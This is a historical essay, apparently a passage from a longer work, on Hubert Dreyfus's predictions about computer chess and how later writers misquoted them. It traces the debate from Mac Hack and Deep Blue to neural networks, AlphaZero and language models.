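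The earlier figures for Mac Hack show how much difference speed makes. With 36 legal moves in each position, perfect move ordering and three minutes per move, a program that examines ten positions a second can search every move to a depth of three levels. If it were a thousand times faster, it could reach seven levels, and if it were a million times faster, ten. Real programs need more time because they order their moves imperfectly and must follow captures. But searching deeper this way requires no new idea about how people recognize danger or notice an undefended rook.

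Dreyfus may therefore have been right about the method he had criticized most. Trying to choose moves as people do, by discarding nearly all options at the start, turned out to be a poor way to build a strong chess program. But he was wrong to blame digital computers for the limits of that method. Papert had pointed out this habit in 1968, when he wrote that the failure of "a particular algorithm" led Dreyfus to think the problem itself could not be solved.

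By December 1988 the chess program Deep Thought was front-page news, and The Spectator (1989) quoted a headline saying that it "Stuns the Chess World". Dreyfus reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do* and kept the passage about saturation. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, fulfilling Simon's prediction about thirty years late. It ran on the kind of computer whose limits Dreyfus had used to explain Mac Hack's stagnation.

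### Deep Blue's recorded games

Martin and Williams think that calling Deep Blue's victory a triumph of brute calculation is "at best a partial truth". They consider Deep Blue's store of past games the most important fact about the machine, apart from the victory itself, and call it a "neglected alternative" in Dreyfus's argument.

It was a real gap in the argument, but the records probably explain less of the victory than Martin and Williams suggest. They help directly only when a position has occurred before, which happens mostly in the opening. After that the program had to search, to an average depth of 17 to 18 levels according to Ensmenger. In the subtitle of a 1999 article, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, describes the database as something that can "direct a search", which suggests that it aided calculation more than it replaced it.

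The idea also had a precedent in Mac Hack's opening book, which Kaufman compiled by hand. Deep Blue's system was a considerable advance because it could automatically weigh the evidence of hundreds of thousands of games. Deep Blue won its six-game match by only one point, so even modest help in the openings could have affected the result.

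## What lessons have later writers drawn from the game, and do they hold?

The only ten-year-old mentioned in Dreyfus's RAND report is one who beat the NSS chess program in October 1960. Later writers turned that result into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, and many retellings of the 1967 game attribute it to Dreyfus, though he never wrote it. The difference matters for any lesson drawn from his defeat, because the invented prediction is much easier to refute than his actual forecast.

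### From one child to all computers

Martin and Williams quote the invented prediction from a 1997 Newsweek article and also cite Christopher Lehmann-Haupt's New York Times review of 24 December 1984. The prediction probably originated in the book he was reviewing, *Hackers*, a history of early programmers first published in 1984. In it, Levy (2010) described Dreyfus's final blow as "the blunt assertion" that no program could play well enough to beat a ten-year-old. Someone may have merged the child on page 6 of the RAND report with the remark on page 10 about "even amateur chess".

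The Newsweek article is not independent confirmation of the story, because its author appears to be Steven Levy, who also wrote *Hackers*. Martin and Williams credit the article to Neil Levy, but Afflictor's *Today, Those Aspects Seem To Loom Larger Than The Technological Achievement* names Steven Levy as the author of the magazine's cover story on the match. Saletan (1997) quotes the cover as reading "Man vs. Machine", which is the article's title in Martin and Williams's bibliography. The wording also suggests that Steven Levy wrote it, since Newsweek's "bluntly asserted" echoes the "blunt assertion" in *Hackers* and both texts call Dreyfus "Herbert".

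Later versions also seem to come from Levy's book. In 2008 Wall wrote that Dreyfus thought no program could defeat "even a 10-year-old child". The same article follows Levy almost word for word on how Greenblatt got time on the PDP-6. In 2020 CASTAC wrote that "Herbert" Dreyfus believed a computer could not beat a human, "even a child".

In June 2026 Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, posted a summary from Google's Gemini to a mailing list on internet history. According to the summary, Dreyfus had "publicly asserted that no computer could ever defeat even a child at chess". Fidelman's reply, *A bit more re John McCarthy* (2026), did not correct this. Fidelman recalled a memo, which he believed was by Marvin Minsky, that answered Dreyfus's "Why Computers Can't Play Chess" with the line "Neither can Dreyfus". Papert wrote both the joke and the heading "Computers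 Can't Play Chess", but Fidelman attributed the joke to Minsky, Papert's more famous colleague, and the heading to Dreyfus.

The version in which Dreyfus said that no machine could beat a child may have lasted because it makes a better story, in which one defeat is enough to make him look foolish.

*Hackers* is more useful on the game itself, because Levy quotes Simon describing the threat to the program's queen and everything that followed. Wall tells the same events in the same order and in much the same words, so his unsourced account probably comes from Simon. That makes it more credible, since Simon was watching, but it also leaves only one known witness to the queen episode.

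### Dennett and Dreyfus on television

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a long-standing opponent of Dreyfus on AI, appeared with him on live American television on 12 May 1997, the day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The programme was probably The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, which covered the match that evening. According to Martin and Williams, Dennett said it was time for the skeptics "to start moving the goal posts". He said Edgar Allan Poe had been sure that no machine could ever play chess, and so had Dreyfus only thirty years before, in an earlier edition of his book. Dreyfus had since changed his mind.

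Dreyfus read aloud the passage from page 10 of the RAND report. He complained that he had put up with this story for 35 years and said he had held "from the beginning" that computers could in principle play world-champion chess.

Dennett's charge does not fit what Dreyfus had published. Dreyfus had conceded in the RAND report that chess was solvable in principle, and in the 1972 edition of his book he called Mac Hack "reasonably competent", which suggests he did not think machines were incapable of playing chess.

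Dreyfus's answer is accurate but incomplete, because "in principle" obscures what he expected in practice. His 1965 concession was about a machine that could calculate the whole maze of moves, but he had expected significant developments in practice to require another kind of computer. Deep Blue's victory was inconsistent with some of what he had written, though a viewer would have come away thinking otherwise. Dreyfus was more accurate about his own words, but Dennett was closer to the truth about what Dreyfus had expected.

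Other skeptics did draw new distinctions between machine and human intelligence after the match. McDermott (1997) noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were rushing to assure the public that the machine was not actually intelligent. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* summarised an argument by Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly but would never be the intellectual equals of people. Such arguments move the goalposts only if the person making them had earlier treated chess as the test.

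In 2017, a few weeks before Dreyfus died, Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had in effect said computers would never play good chess "because they can't have intuition". The reason is a fair summary of Dreyfus's argument about "zeroing in", but the "never" is wrong, and Dennett had heard the correction in person twenty years earlier. Dennett also remembered the defeat as coming "to the great cheers of the AI crowd". According to Levy, however, Peter Samson, one of the MIT programmers, recalled Dreyfus looking around, puzzled that nobody was cheering. Dennett may have meant the reaction outside the room, since Greenblatt said in an interview quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki that the result "immediately got quite a bit of publicity".

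### The lesson against the skeptic

The case against Dreyfus is good even without the invented prediction. Thirteen months after his forecast, a program was playing tournament chess on an ordinary digital computer, and before the end of 1967 it had reached roughly the level of an average tournament player. Greenblatt needed neither a new kind of machine nor a theory of how people notice an undefended rook. Dreyfus had looked at a handful of early programs on slow computers and wrongly concluded that digital computers in general had the same limits.

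Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that some limit exists in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. Mac Hack is no evidence against the first claim, since any machine has some limit. It is evidence against the second, at least in chess, and stronger evidence against the third, where Dreyfus was most specific. Papert thought that only claims about where the limits lay had any bearing on research.

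Papert also compared AI to aviation to explain why the field seemed to be stagnating. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners each dealt with a narrow technical problem. An outsider who counts only finished machines will think that such a field is slowing down when it is maturing. This is plausible, but people could use it to excuse almost any lack of progress, since a stuck field might also be full of specialists with narrow problems. Chess was a better test because a program's results against people did not depend on anyone's opinion of the field.

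Others besides Dreyfus underestimated chess programs. According to Wall, Minsky was Greenblatt's thesis adviser and tried to discourage him, saying there was little hope of progress in chess software. Yet Minsky was optimistic about AI in general, and predicted in the 1960s that within a generation researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating it. McDermott admitted that in 1996, the year before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he had told his introductory AI class that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

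These are reasons to be humble about forecasting chess, but Dreyfus's case differs from the other two. McDermott had misjudged how long the work would take and could correct himself by changing a date, whereas Dreyfus had given a theory of why the work would stop, so when it continued, he had to explain what was wrong with the theory.

### The lesson in the skeptic's favor

Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 played badly and that Simon's promise of a computer world champion by November 1967 was doubtful. The SIGART newsletter responded by printing a truncated quotation, and Papert responded with a joke about Dreyfus's chess. Papert added that a taxi driver and his maiden Aunt Agatha shared Dreyfus's conclusions and expressed them just as well.

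In his 1993 book *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Crevier judged that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved correct, and that researchers might have acted on them much sooner if Dreyfus had put them less aggressively. Crevier's judgement fits what happened to work on common sense. In 1982 Minsky himself told a reporter that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

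It fits chess less well, because programmers made progress with more of the "counting out" that Dreyfus thought had no future. Anyone who took his advice about chess in 1965 would have waited for a different kind of computer.

The complaint that Dreyfus was ridiculed also needs some qualification. Papert's jokes came with long technical criticism, and he said he objected to Dreyfus's arguments, whatever their conclusions. Dreyfus himself had begun by comparing the field to alchemy, and his critics' rudeness did not make his forecast more accurate. He was still entitled to be quoted accurately, and people who knew only the shortened version of the quotation could not tell which of his claims Mac Hack had tested.

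### What Dreyfus thought in 1992

The lessons look different when applied to Dreyfus's wider forecast. In the 1960s he held that intelligent behavior "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer", meaning digital computers. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) narrowed his attack to symbolic AI, the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules, which the philosopher John Haugeland named "Good Old-Fashioned AI". He admitted that nobody had proved it impossible, but he thought it had reached a dead end and saw "no reason to think it could ever succeed".

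By then he had a fuller argument from his brother Stuart, which used chess as an example. A beginner follows rules about material and control of the center. With experience, the player learns to notice features that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side, then to set goals, and then to see at a glance where a position is heading. For a grandmaster, the right move simply comes to mind. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the beginner's rules were still operating unconsciously, any more than a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

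Critics replied that symbols and rules were the only known way to explain how a brain or machine could do this. The brothers had first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, which Dreyfus admitted was unconvincing. Neural networks gave them a better answer. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A designer gives it example inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths until the network's responses match, so nobody has to state the rule that links inputs to outputs.

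Dreyfus welcomed this work, though he wondered whether its early successes would generalize any better than those of the 1960s. He also wrote that computers simulating such networks did not count as "physical symbol systems", the machines his critique was about. This was a more important change of position than the one Dennett accused him of. In 1965 he had written that the most difficult kinds of intelligence needed a different sort of computer, but by 1992 he allowed that a new sort of program on the same computer might be enough.

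### Did symbolic AI lose, or did Dreyfus?

Neural networks running on digital computers now play better than any human at chess and go, the two games Dreyfus had called "uncomputable". In 2026 they also proved major open conjectures in mathematics. These results count against his doubt about whether neural networks' successes would generalize.

Dreyfus's defenders can still count the success of neural networks as a victory over symbolic AI. A computer running a neural network follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about rooks or danger. Dreyfus had said that experts could not put their skill into explicit rules, and the networks succeeded without anyone doing so. In 1992 he singled out Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter millions of commonsense facts by hand, as doomed. Lenat hoped that Cyc would one day answer questions about books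 and articles. Language models now do this, and they learned to do it by training on text.

Critics point out that a neural network, although it borrows an idea from the brain, is still a formal program of multiplications and additions running on a digital computer. As Papert described Dreyfus's position, some intelligent activities were beyond "any conceivable digital computer", which makes no exception for cleverer programs or for networks simulated on digital chips.

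People still argue online about whether Dreyfus was criticizing only the algorithms of 1965 or digital computers in general. His 1972 book supports the second reading. In it he wrote that attempts to program digital computers with full adult intelligence "must fail" in the area of everyday, non-formal behavior. He was more careful about games like chess, saying that how far heuristics could go was "an empirical question." But he thought there was already ample evidence of trouble, and his examples included the failure to produce a chess champion, prove interesting theorems or translate languages, all of which digital computers have since done.

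In 1992 Dreyfus discussed Lenat's example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Lenat had used it to show how much knowledge a reader needs to tell what "it" refers to, and asked what would change if Mary had smashed it or pressed her nose against it. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining how they would feel and by knowing how to move around in the world, so a human body might be necessary for acquiring common sense, even from books. Language models have no bodies, yet they routinely handle such sentences. Their success supports his view that a list of facts was the wrong approach, but counts against his explanation of why.

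Chess is a bad example for Dreyfus's defenders, because Deep Blue reached the top level with symbolic methods. His forecast about chess would have been wrong even if neural networks had never worked. Go is a better example for them, since Go programs reached the top level only after their designers turned to neural networks.

Martin and Williams interpret the story more sympathetically. In 2025 they used it to argue that Deep Blue and ChatGPT both draw on a record of human skill, Deep Blue on the games of grandmasters and ChatGPT on a huge body of text. They describe such programs as parts of a partnership with people, and think Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique to account for them. They also remarked that deductive logic did not, so far, seem to be ChatGPT's strongest suit, but the proofs of 2026 have already made that remark a poor guide to what neural networks can do.

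The idea of borrowed human skill fits language models fairly well, but it does not explain AlphaZero, the best-known neural network in chess. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess and go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its network gives each legal move a probability, and the program spends most of its search on the most likely moves. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the conventional chess program it beat. This selective search is closer to "zeroing in" than anything Greenblatt wrote, and it runs on digital computers.
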